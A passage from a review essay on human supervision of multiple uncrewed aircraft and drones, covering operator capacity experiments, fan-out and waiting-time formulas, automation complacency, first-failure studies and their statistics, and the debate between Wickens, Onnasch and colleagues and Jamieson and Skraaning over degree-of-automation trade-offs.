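*Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles* (Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre, 2004) compared supervising three aircraft with supervising five at the US Air Force Academy. An earlier experiment with the same simulation had found no significant difference between two aircraft and four, except in combination with other variables. In the later experiment, twenty-four cadets practised until they performed every task perfectly, then each completed one eight-minute trial with three aircraft and one with five. The table lists the five tasks in the order of priority given in the instructions.

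| Task | Measure | Three aircraft | Five aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify unknown aircraft | Response time | 8.5 s | 11.9 s |
| Accept or reject proposed routes | Response time | 6.1 s | 7.7 s |
| Mark enemy tanks in images | Correct | 92% | 92% |
| Answer a status light within 10 seconds | Correct | 91% | 71% |
| Count symbols on the map | Average errors | 0.8–1.2 | 2.4–2.9 |

The ranges in the last row cover two sets of symbols the cadets used. With five aircraft, cadets failed on 29% of the status lights, against 9% with three. They were also slower to identify unknown aircraft and to decide on routes, but they marked tanks just as accurately.

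The order of priority explains part of this pattern. Most of the extra errors came from the two lowest-ranked tasks, where a sensible operator with too much to do would let performance slip. A missed status light is poor evidence of complacency when the instructions put three other tasks ahead of it. The light was also visible for only ten seconds and easy to overlook while working on an image, which makes it the kind of signal that the checking calculation describes.

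The route task came closer to testing over-acceptance. The computer proposed a new route, and the cadet had to reject it if it passed through a threat area or crossed another aircraft's route. The software recorded more than 70 measures, of which Nelson and colleagues analyzed four, and the one for this task was response time. They do not report how many bad routes the cadets accepted with three aircraft and with five. The slower decisions suggest that cadets did not cope by approving every route on sight, but part of the delay may have come before they noticed the proposal.

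The flights included no emergencies. Nelson and colleagues suspected that a fire or a missile hit on one aircraft might justify limiting a supervisor to two or three aircraft, but they did not test this.

### Sixteen missiles

In a simulation with many more vehicles, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk missiles and reassign them in flight to urgent new targets, while also doing secondary tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, their situation awareness and their scores on three performance measures fell significantly. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with a similar decline among air traffic controllers when they handle 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. They also proposed a rule of thumb that performance declines once an operator is busy more than 70% of the time.

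The cadets struggled with five aircraft and the Navy personnel with 16 missiles, a difference that comes mainly from how much attention each vehicle needed. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues point out that the missiles flew and navigated themselves, and that a fast one-way flight leaves little time for anything except choosing a target. Their review puts the number of vehicles one operator can control at four or five when the automation helps with navigation and mission decisions need the operator's consent. The number reaches 8 to 12 only with more automation.

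Those figures are tentative because each is the largest number that operators handled acceptably in one experiment, and acceptability was usually judged by expert observation. The Air Force's 2002 comparison of consent and exception tested no more than four aircraft, so it couldn't have found a capacity above four. Success at changing a missile's target is also weak evidence of how many silent faults a supervisor would notice among twelve missiles.

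More recent work has tried to separate monitoring from intervening. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, from Coventry University, attributes the wide range of published estimates, from two vehicles to twelve, partly to experiments that mixed the two tasks. In the checking calculation, such experiments combine the time for a check with the time for everything else. The Coventry team had 24 people monitor three to nine simulated self-driving road vehicles without intervening. Moran (2025), in *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor*, reports the result as a safe limit of five. That limit is for road vehicles on suburban streets, and an aircraft in open sky may need fewer checks or longer ones.

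In a study funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and described in IEEE Spectrum, one person managed a swarm of more than 100 ground and air vehicles. During a demanding multiday urban exercise, the operators were overloaded only 3% of the time. Operators with a low workload can still miss failures, though. An operator who never looks at individual vehicles will feel little strain from them and will also miss their unannounced faults.

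### Capacity and waiting time

Engineers have also tried to calculate how many vehicles one person can control. The usual starting point, from work on ground robots, is called fan-out. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back. While one vehicle runs unattended, the operator can deal with others in turn, so

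fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If a vehicle can run alone for 15 minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the operator can serve 15 others in the meantime, for a total of 16.

This assumes that the operator always turns to a vehicle the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that vehicles also have to wait, for three reasons. During an interaction, a vehicle waits while the operator works out what to do. In a queue, it waits while the operator finishes with another vehicle. It also waits when the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help, which they attribute to a loss of situation awareness. They count the first kind as part of interaction time and add the other two to the formula as waiting time (WT):

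fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With the same vehicle and one minute of waiting, capacity falls from 16 to about eight.

In the MIT strike experiment with four aircraft, estimated waits averaged 81.5 seconds during interactions, 35.0 seconds in queues, and 263.7 seconds for the operator to notice a problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Including waiting lowered the predicted capacity in the busier session by 36% for the version that fired automatically and by as much as 67% for the others.

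The account is useful for complacency research because it treats the delay before an operator notices a problem as central to how many aircraft one person can supervise. But the measure of that delay is ambiguous. The software counted an aircraft as unnoticed when it needed attention and the operator was doing nothing else. It measured activity from mouse clicks and time stamps, so an operator who was checking the other three aircraft by eye would have looked inactive. In the illustrative calculation, a diligent operator takes 50 seconds to check four aircraft, so an average of 25 seconds passes before the operator can notice a new problem. Some of the 263.7 seconds may be the same unavoidable delay, and some may be time when participants had decided to leave an aircraft alone.

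Cummings and Mitchell had expected complacency to leave problems unnoticed when firing was automatic. The level of automation made no significant difference overall (p = .144). In the busier session, the group with automatic firing left problems unnoticed for less time than the group with the recommending aid (p = .046), who had become absorbed in perfecting the schedule. Automatic firing also removed a common cause of these waits, forgetting to arm and fire. The researchers warn against generalising because each group had only three people.

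The formula has another weakness for predicting larger numbers. The experiment always used four aircraft, so it measured waits at that number only. Queues and unnoticed problems should both grow as aircraft are added. Return to the vehicle that runs alone for 15 minutes, and suppose that the one-minute wait came from an experiment with four aircraft. If waiting grows in proportion to the number, each aircraft adds 15 seconds, and the capacity n has to satisfy

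n = 900 / (60 + 15n) + 1

The solution is about 6.6, so the operator could manage six aircraft, compared with eight when the wait was fixed. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit, but this result suggests that even that limit is too high for large numbers of aircraft.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a later model from the same laboratory that assigned a cost to fuel, missed targets and delays in the strike mission. Performance was best with two to four aircraft and declined markedly beyond about five. The model does not estimate how often an operator of five aircraft would approve a bad plan.

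### Number of aircraft and reliability together

An experiment can show whether extra aircraft make operators more complacent only if it varies both the number of aircraft and the reliability of the automation. The clearest example is the Air Force's 2002 experiment, in which operators lost more trust in the less reliable aid as the number of aircraft rose. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues add that lower trust partly explained the poorer performance with that aid, especially when each operator had more aircraft.

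This interaction is some evidence against complacency, because people with more aircraft trusted the imperfect aid less. They may have trusted it less simply because they saw more errors. If each aircraft produced ten recommendations, an aid that was right 95% of the time would have made an average of half an error with one aircraft and two errors with four, even though it was equally reliable in both cases. So few errors per person would hardly be enough to calculate an over-acceptance rate for each number of aircraft.

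Two other experiments also compared different numbers of aircraft. Levinthal and Wickens used two and four, but the Illinois summary of their work gives no figures. The Air Force's routing experiment used one and three, but it varied the level of automation rather than its reliability.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that Dunlap (2006) tested a system that proposed plans for four, six and eight armed aircraft. Operators could accept, reject or replace each plan. The plans were usually correct, and operators came to accept them automatically. At higher levels of automation, they destroyed more objects that were not targets. The final design limited the operator to four aircraft. The automatic acceptance and mistaken attacks are a stronger sign of complacency than anything in the 2002 experiment, but the review links the attacks to the level of automation and does not report them by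 number of aircraft.

A proper test would give people different numbers of aircraft, for example two, four and eight, at two levels of automation reliability, and count the unannounced failures and wrong recommendations they let through. The experimenters could keep each aircraft's failure rate the same, but then people with eight aircraft would meet four times as many failures as people with two, which may keep them alert. They could instead keep the total number of failures the same, but then each aircraft would become more dependable as the number grows, and an ideal operator would check it less. Running both versions would separate the two effects.

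Experiments would also need to record where operators looked. In the checking calculation, going from four aircraft to eight halves the share of failures caught even if the operator is just as diligent. Only a shortfall beyond that, or a drop in checking time that other work can't explain, would suggest complacency. Detecting such a shortfall takes many failures. An experiment needs roughly 170 failures in each condition to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 60% from one of 45%, even if every failure is independent of the others. At one failure every ten minutes, that is about 28 hours of supervision per condition.

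## Failures far rarer than those in the laboratory

Across the two surveillance tasks in the two-hour ALOA session, the less reliable aid gave a wrong recommendation every 2.5 minutes on average, and the more reliable one every 7.5 minutes. An operational aircraft may fly for many hours without a failure that the operator must deal with. An operator who sees an error every few minutes has a constant reason to check, and may behave differently from one who hasn't seen an error for weeks.

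The size of this gap is uncertain, because a public failure or intervention rate for a real one-to-many drone operation is hard to find. The delivery company Wing says that automation completes its flights while operators monitor the whole system and "respond only as needed", but this doesn't indicate how often they need to respond. CANSO, a trade body for air traffic control organisations, reports that drone traffic management supported 500,000 US flights in the first five months of 2026. A fact sheet from Zipline, another delivery company, mentions hundreds of thousands of test flights. Calculating a failure rate from these flight counts would also require the number of failures.

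Incident reports don't supply that count. In September 2026, the trade site DroneXL described two Zipline aircraft that came down by parachute in Texas. Under Zipline's procedure, an aircraft that cannot resolve a problem in flight deploys its parachute and sounds an alert, and an employee recovers it. An aircraft can therefore fail without the remote supervisor having to notice anything. Official reports might eventually help, but Zipline has asked regulators to exempt it from reporting service difficulties and mechanical interruptions, according to the US association for agricultural aviation (NAAA, 2026).

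Suppose, for illustration, that each aircraft has one failure requiring its operator's attention every 1,000 flight hours. An operator with 20 aircraft would then face one failure every 50 hours, while the better ALOA aid made errors 400 times as often. The operator would have to supervise 8,000 aircraft to face failures at the laboratory rate.

Less checking is also reasonable when failures are rarer. In the calculation based on the 1992 gauge-monitoring study, catching one failure of the 87.5% reliable automation took 30 glances. If the same 10-second fault appeared once in 50 hours, on a single display that covered the whole fleet, each catch would take 18,000 glances. Operators who sensibly check less often may therefore miss a larger share of rare failures without being complacent.

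### What happens at the first failure

Some experiments come closer to real conditions by letting the automation fail only once. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) compared a simple monitoring task, a complex one performed alone, and a complex one combined with other work. In the simple and combined conditions, more participants caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than when it came in the last ten. With the complex task alone, participants did equally well in both periods.

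So people can monitor poorly even when they have no earlier failures to learn from. The cause may differ between conditions. The decline on the simple task looks like an ordinary vigilance decrement. Performance on the complex task alone stayed steady, which matches the 1993 result for the gauges alone, so competing work is a likely cause of the decline in the combined condition. The experiment compared minutes within one session, whereas a real supervisor might wait months for a failure.

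Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, followed people for longer. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring a display for failures. The second study tested whether they could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and performance with highly reliable systems kept falling as participants gained experience. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) later published a journal article on the same subject, *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*.

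Bailey's result seems to conflict with the 1993 experiment, where the level of constant reliability made no significant difference. Both could be right if reliability matters mainly when it is very high. People who see an aid fail twice in ten minutes are still reminded that it can fail, which hardly happens when it has worked for several sessions. Participants who trusted the automation more also monitored it worse, but this is a correlation. High trust may be a reasonable response to a system that has hardly ever failed.

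The largest body of data comes from pilots in simulators of ordinary crewed aircraft. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 studies in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft entering the runway or a warning light coming on. It compared the first such event in an experiment with later ones.

| Where the event appeared | First event missed | Later events missed |
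|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |
| All events | 48% | 29% |

Pilots missed almost half of the first events, although every event was visible to anyone who looked in the right place. They were more than twice as likely to miss a first event as a later one when it happened outside the window, but the order made no difference for events inside the cockpit. In a companion paper, *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) suggest that pilots know from real flying that instruments and systems fail, so even the first warning light in a simulator doesn't come as a complete surprise.

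Many of these misses have little to do with complacency about automation. No automated system was supposed to watch the runway for the pilot, so a pilot who overlooked an aircraft there had not trusted a machine too much. Hooey and colleagues attribute the problem partly to complacency but also to displays that kept the pilots' attention inside the cockpit.

Four of the studies that Hooey and colleagues pooled came closer to testing over-acceptance, because the pilots received a wrong instruction from air traffic control. Some instructions were impossible, such as an order to climb to an altitude below the current one, and others were possible but dangerous, such as a turn onto an occupied taxiway. Pilots missed 85% of the dangerous instructions when they arrived only as text, compared with 50% when the pilots also heard them spoken. A supervisor who receives a flawed route on a screen faces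 a similar task. But these pilots were trusting a controller, who has authority over them, and people may question a machine more readily.

None of these first-failure experiments had a participant supervise several aircraft. The nearest case is the Air Force's 2011 routing experiment, in which participants missed a router error after a series of reliable trials, though this is an example rather than a measured rate. Very few studies of several aircraft have measured aircraft losses or similar safety events, according to ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a review of about 100 papers for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

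A study by Oregon State University and Wing did use a large fleet and an infrequent event. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) had six of Wing's pilots each supervise two one-hour simulated shifts, with an average of 27 to 76 aircraft in the air, depending on the experimental condition. Late in each shift, the weather report changed to show weather in which the pilots were expected to pause operations. Although the pilots knew roughly when an update was due, a few had not paused the system more than five minutes after the change, and Adams and colleagues think they probably hadn't noticed it. The change was neither an automation failure nor a surprise, so the result is not direct evidence about complacency. It does suggest that people can miss a silent change of text even when they have been told to expect an update, and an unannounced fault should be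 harder to notice.

### One surprise per participant

Experimenters can surprise each participant with a first failure only once. Afterwards the participant knows that the system can fail and may watch it more closely. A two-hour session therefore provides one yes-or-no answer per person, whereas each participant with the better ALOA aid received 16 wrong recommendations in the same time. Participants must also not learn about the failure beforehand, which is difficult to ensure when they are students on the same course.

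Suppose that 24 people each meet one first failure and 12 of them miss it. The best estimate of the miss rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 69%. One standard method includes every true rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.5 − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/24)

A perfect result leaves doubt as well. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that n people all catch the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with no misses:

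p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If none of 24 people misses the failure, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 12%, so operators could still be missing one failure in nine.

| Participants | Interval if half miss the failure | Upper limit if nobody misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% to 75% | 22% |
| 24 | 31% to 69% | 12% |
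| 96 | 40% to 60% | 3% |
| 300 | 44% to 56% | 1% |

Comparing two conditions is even harder. Distinguishing a detection rate of 60% from one of 45% takes about 170 first failures per condition, and since each person supplies only one, the experiment needs about 340 people. If each worked for four hours before the automation failed, the length of the MIT missions, the experiment would take about 1,360 hours of participants' time.

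Testing each participant on only one failure also cannot show whether some people miss failures much more often than others. If 12 of 24 participants miss the failure, half the group might nearly always miss such a failure, or everyone might miss it half the time. Selecting better operators could help greatly in the first case but not at all in the second. Adding participants would narrow the interval around the miss rate but would not show which case is true.

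Adding participants would also not show whether the result holds for other kinds of failure. Experimenters usually script the same single failure for everyone, and how visible it is may determine whether participants notice it. The rate at which they miss a gauge drifting slightly off centre is poor evidence of how often they would miss an aircraft that stops moving on the map.

Pooling studies can provide more first failures. Hooey and colleagues added up the raw counts, so one miss out of five in one study and 30 out of 50 in another would become 31 out of 55, or 56%. This rightly gives larger studies more weight. But the pooled studies differ in their displays, pilots and events, and some categories remain very small. The highest miss rate for any phase of flight, 50% during departure, came from a single study with eight pilots. If each pilot met one event, the 95% interval is about 22%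 to 78%.

Researchers can simulate as many surprises as they like with a computer model. Wickens and colleagues built one that simulates a pilot's gaze moving around the cockpit at two fixations a second. The gaze tends to move to places that stand out, change often or matter for the task, and long eye movements are less likely because they take more effort. In each run, an event appears, and the model records a miss if the gaze doesn't reach it within 7.5 seconds. The predicted miss rate is the share of misses over 1,000 runs.

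The model's predictions came within 14 percentage points of the pooled miss rates in all six conditions that Wickens and colleagues tested, with a correlation of .73. With only six independent points, a correlation of that size would not reach the usual level of statistical significance. The model did worst at predicting the effect of surprise. For events outside the window, the published slope implies a predicted difference of about 10 percentage points between first and later events, but the actual difference was 27. Wickens and colleagues suggest that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones, because the pilot has not yet realised that anything can go wrong. If so, modellers cannot use data on frequent failures to learn how operators handle the first one.

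### Too many failures, too little at stake

Frequent failures could make laboratory operators look more watchful than real ones. The pooled pilot data support this but exaggerate the effect, because studies of first events more often used a "highway in the sky", a cockpit display that shows the flight path as a tunnel and draws the pilot's eyes away from the window. With this display, pilots missed 55% of first events outside the cockpit, compared with 33% without it.

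The figures allow a rough correction. Hooey and colleagues put the miss rate for both kinds of outside event combined at 22% without the highway display. First events raise that average, so the rate for later events alone must be lower. If both papers drew on the same studies, the difference between first and later events without the display is at least 11 percentage points. That is a substantial effect of surprise, but it could be less than half of the 27 points in the uncorrected comparison.

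Bailey's finding that performance fell with highly reliable systems also suggests that operators miss more failures when failures are rare, as does the router error missed after a reliable run. The evidence against an effect of frequency is weaker. Foroughi and colleagues found little difference in detection between more and less reliable displays, but their participants encountered failures throughout the session. The equal miss rates for first and later cockpit events are harder to discount, because a supervisor of uncrewed aircraft also works from displays. Hooey and colleagues' explanation would account for them if supervisors, unlike the pilots, had never known their systems to fail. An operator who regularly hears of faults elsewhere in the fleet might be less surprised by a failure.

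Even first-failure experiments probably understate how unexpected a real failure would be. The automation typically works for only minutes or hours before it fails, and participants may suspect that the experimenters have planned something. An employer could test more realistic intervals by inserting a simulated failure into an ordinary shift every few months. More frequent simulations would produce more data but would make failures less rare, which would change the behaviour under study.

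Laboratory studies may also overstate complacency. Participants in many of these experiments had trained for an hour or two, and knowing the system better might help them see which displays need attention. Bailey's participants, however, monitored highly reliable automation less well as they gained experience. People may learn to look away from automation as they spend more hours with it working, sometimes with good reason, as several students in MIT's experiment with chimes suggested.

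Practice with failures is more promising. Hooey and colleagues propose training that reminds pilots of what could go wrong, and write that forewarning reduced misses by 19 percentage points. That figure compares first events with later ones, so the pilots were forewarned by an earlier event in the same experiment. A verbal reminder may do less, and its effect may fade over months without a failure.

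Low stakes may also lead laboratory studies to exaggerate complacency. Participants in the 1992 study had little reason to worry about a fault that cleared itself, whereas a supervisor who might lose an aircraft or injure someone has a strong reason to keep looking. The most relevant evidence is that Illinois pilots competing for small cash prizes responded better to alarms, though the prizes may not have been the reason. Answering an alarm is also easier than finding a fault that produces none. None of the first-failure studies compared a large penalty for a miss with a small one.

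Accident records cannot show how often trained people with much to lose miss a rare fault, because they leave out most of the flights on which someone caught the failure in time. Wickens and colleagues had planned to include reports from the US National Transportation Safety Board, but in nearly all of the relevant ones the pilots eventually noticed the problem, so they could not calculate a miss rate. Some laboratory "misses" may likewise be failures that the participant would have noticed after the experiment's time limit. The difference between a late detection and a miss matters to a supervisor only if the aircraft can still be saved.

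## Trained operators and real one-to-many flights

Many participants in the multi-aircraft experiments were students, and even the military participants had often spent only an hour or two with the system. Professional operators have more practice, which could help them notice a failure. They also have settled habits and opinions about automation, which could help or hinder them. None of the experiments described so far gave the same failures to trained operators and novices. At MIT, people with military experience did poorly in the ten-minute missions and well in the four-hour one, but neither experiment counted missed automation failures. The best evidence on professionals comes from people who supervised one aircraft or none.

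### Army operators and an unreliable target aid

In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), Wilson, Long and colleagues tested 22 US Army drone operators with an average of 878 flight hours and about six years in the job. They wanted a reliable way to raise or lower operators' trust so that later experiments could study how fatigue affects it.

Each operator spent an hour in the Army's mission simulator, controlling the camera of a single Gray Eagle drone while others supposedly managed the aircraft. The main task was to search a crowded civilian area for a high-value target. The operators also tried a new aid that alerted them to the positions of enemy armoured vehicles. Before each alert disappeared, they had to look at the spot and report whether a vehicle was there. The share of false alerts was 10% for 11 operators and 30% for the other 11.

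The two groups gave almost the same ratings on both trust questionnaires (p = .77 and p = .82). They differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations, whereas the team had expected a difference of about 1.0 based on earlier research.

This result is weak evidence that professionals ignore an aid's reliability. The team had planned to test 34 people, but the pandemic cut recruitment short. With 11 people per group, the 95% confidence interval around the small difference runs from about −0.7 to almost +1.0 standard deviations, so it barely excludes the effect the team expected. The operators may also have seen too few errors to tell the aids apart. If each operator received 20 alerts, for example, the better aid would have given two false ones and the worse aid six, all during a more important search task.

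Answers did differ on two individual questions. Operators with the 90% aid were more likely to call it consistent and to say they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. But a few items on a long questionnaire will often differ by chance, and the team used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the predicted direction.

Wilson and colleagues also report that the aid's accuracy affected trust most among the most tired operators. Everyone took part in the evening, after a duty day that began at about 5:30 a.m. The analysis split 22 people into six groups by accuracy and fatigue, with fewer than four people in each on average, so one or two unusual operators could have produced the pattern.

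The operators' actions would have been more useful than their trust ratings for studying complacency. Every alert had a right answer, so the share of false alerts that operators confirmed could have been used to measure over-acceptance. The team recorded how often operators clicked on the aid's suggested targets but reports no results for this measure.

Experience can also lead professionals to underuse automation. Wilson and colleagues cite Army operators who land the Shadow drone manually, even though its automatic landing system is highly reliable and the long checklist for manual landing adds chances for error.

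### Eighteen experiments on the degree of automation

A broader dispute about professionals began with a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. They combined 18 experiments, from air traffic control to process control, to test what they called the lumberjack effect, in which more automation helps while it works but does more harm when it fails.

They compared systems by degree of automation, which combines how much the machine does with which stages of the job it does. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more at any stage or takes on a later one.

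The experiments used very different measures, and few reported effect sizes. Onnasch and colleagues therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment, giving two conditions the same rank if their results did not differ significantly. They then calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, between the degree of automation and each outcome. Tau is +1 if the outcome rises significantly with every step in automation and −1 if it falls significantly with every step.

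Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and performance is significantly worse at the highest than at the other two, which tie. Of the three possible pairs of conditions, two run against automation and one is a tie, so

τ = −2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ −0.82

The overall results were averages of these correlations.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
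| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −.34 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |

The benefit in routine use is the best-supported finding. The harm after a breakdown was significant only in a one-tailed test (p = .03). A two-tailed test, which allows for an effect in either direction, would give a p-value of about .06.

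Onnasch and colleagues emphasised the step from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that spanned this step, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −.90, but only two of them measured such performance, and the same three researchers conducted both. The result is a reasonable warning about automation that makes decisions, but two closely related experiments are a narrow basis for a general rule.

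The meta-analysis included two experiments with uncrewed aircraft, the Air Force's first routing experiment with ALOA and MIT's strike mission with four aircraft. Neither was among the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, so the average of −.34 includes no data on how a supervisor of several aircraft copes when the automation stops working.

It also leaves out most of what this field means by complacency. Onnasch and colleagues defined failure as a complete breakdown, after which the person has to do the task by hand. They grouped missed problems and acceptance of wrong advice with questionnaires and other measures of situation awareness, so neither average gives an over-acceptance rate.

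### How few of the participants were professionals

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology study control rooms in nuclear power plants. In their 2018 paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they objected that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and they saw little sign of the trade-off in those four. The table gives the effects of more automation as the meta-analysis coded them.

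| Experiment | Participants | Routine performance | After a breakdown | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force routing | Military personnel outside their own specialism | Worse | Not included | No difference |
| MIT strike mission | Students, cadets and serving military | No difference | Not included | No difference |
| Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) | Air traffic controllers | No difference | No difference | No difference |
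| Sarter and Schroeder (2001) | Airline pilots | Better | Not included | Not included |

The two uncrewed-aircraft experiments provide little evidence about professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the MIT participants as active-duty military, but the twelve also included students. The Air Force participants were doing a job they had not trained for.

"No difference" is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the coding counts every non-significant result as a tie. The MIT experiment had three people at each level of automation, so even a large difference would probably have been coded as a tie. In Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, 20 experienced controllers tended to find conflicts between aircraft better by hand than with a conflict-detection aid that had failed, but the difference was not significant (p = .14) and was also coded as a tie.

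Omitting the pilots is more serious. Onnasch and colleagues cite Sarter and Schroeder's experiment in their text as one that found the trade-off, with pilots performing better when the automation was right and worse when it was wrong. But the experiment has no entry for performance after a breakdown, presumably because the pilots received wrong advice rather than losing the aid. A supervisor with a faulty route planner also gets wrong advice, so the experiment is some evidence that professional pilots are vulnerable to it too.

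Onnasch and colleagues classed three of the experiments in their meta-analysis as using experts, and reported that expertise made no difference to the trade-off. With so few experiments, only an enormous difference could have been detected. Jamieson and Skraaning were right that the meta-analysis could not establish what happens with professionals, but for the same reason it could not show that professionals escape the trade-off.

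### Nuclear crews with automated procedures

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. Eight crews of three used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system, both manually and at three degrees of automation. In each scenario, a valve failed to close and the crew had to deal with it.

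The trade-off predicts that crews with more automation would have a lower workload, know less about the plant and handle the failure worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found that automation had no significant effect on workload or on how crews handled the failure, and that situation awareness rose with automation. The detailed statistics come from *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a presentation of what appears to be the same experiment.

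| Measure | Direction with more automation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better | F(3, 63) = 2.68 |
| Operators' rating of cooperation with the automation | Worse | F(3, 63) = 14.69 |
| Operators' rating of difficulty staying in control of the procedure | Worse | F(3, 63) = 5.12 |

The result for situation awareness is the weakest of the three. Jamieson and Skraaning give its p-value as .05, but their F of 2.68 is just below the roughly 2.75 needed for significance at the 5% level. They base their stronger claim on a test for a steady rise across the four conditions, which showed a large effect.

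In their 2018 comparison with the meta-analysis, Jamieson and Skraaning entered this result as a correlation of +1. Under the meta-analysis's coding rule, +1 would mean every condition differed significantly from every other. If 24 operators each worked in all four conditions, evenly spaced differences of that size would produce an F of about 13. The experiment suggests that automation may have improved situation awareness, but the +1 makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

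An earlier experiment in a French simulator also varied the automation of procedures. Routine work was more efficient with automated procedures, F(2, 10) = 6.80, but automation had no significant effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. The degrees of freedom match a sample of only six people. Jamieson and Skraaning call them licensed operators in one place but say elsewhere that most were engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures.

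The presentation adds a 2009 study in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and crews had to help when something failed. To find cases in which the operators had lost track of events, Jamieson and Skraaning picked out unusual results from the records and asked process experts to examine them. This left 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the operators had kept up. After examining the 17 more closely, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. But the experiment did not vary the level of automation, so it can't show whether the crews would have done better or worse with less.

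### What counts as an automation failure

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues make the strongest criticism of the crew experiment in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, pointing out that the valve broke while the procedure system kept working. They argue that a proper test would have made the procedure system disappear or suggest a wrong step. More help from a working system might well improve a crew's handling of a broken valve.

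If an aid correctly reports an engine fault and the drone supervisor responds well, that shows the aid was useful, but not that the supervisor would notice if the aid failed to report the next fault.

Wickens and colleagues raise four other objections. One is that the measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which plant parameters were important, not what state those parameters were in. An operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Similarly, a supervisor of several aircraft could know that fuel is critical without knowing that the third aircraft is running low.

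They also suspect, justifiably, that eight crews were too few. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations of the within-crew differences. The study could easily have missed a smaller loss that would still matter in a nuclear plant. The crews also met a valve failure in every scenario, so after the first they had reason to expect another.

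Crews rated it harder to stay involved as automation increased, which fits the trade-off and conflicts with the main conclusion. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight. The ratings can't replace a count of missed failures, but experienced operators may recognise a risk that a few short scenarios don't expose.

The last objection is that the crew experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not assess the trade-off between the benefit of automation when it works and the harm when it fails.

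Jamieson and Skraaning had already answered some of these points in 2018. They noted that other experiments at the same laboratory had used similar methods and found the expected effects, and that the situation-awareness measure had responded to differences between scenarios. This makes it less likely that their methods were too crude, though a method can detect one kind of effect and miss another.

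In their direct reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning maintain the sceptical conclusion. They argue that a null result is also informative, and suspect that the effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. The effects may be that small, but an experiment that could reliably detect only very large effects can't establish this. They would need a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any loss that matters.

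The two sides partly agree. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they call the question open. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the predictions may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but they object to designers using those predictions for complex work without better evidence.

*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation safety events to argue that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly. Skraaning and Jamieson distinguish faults inside the automation from failures that occur when a working system receives bad data or meets a situation its designers did not foresee. They also include breakdowns between the person and the machine, such as a hidden mode change.

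Experiments with several aircraft already include some of this variety. The ALOA router proposed bad routes for no reason the operator could see, whereas MIT's automatic firing followed its old orders after commanders had cancelled a target. A supervisor can learn to predict the second kind of error, but not the first, because it follows from a message that the automation has not taken into account. A professional who knows what information the automation lacks might therefore catch many more of the predictable errors than a student would, but no more of the unexplained ones. An experiment that mixed the two could show only a small average advantage for professionals even if their advantage on the predictable errors was large.

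### When to land a disturbed drone

*Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances* (May 2026) reports an experiment that used drone hardware instead of a fully simulated aircraft. Participants watched an autonomous system on a hardware-in-the-loop test platform, which connects real components to a controlled test. The researchers disturbed the system by different amounts, and participants could trigger an emergency landing.

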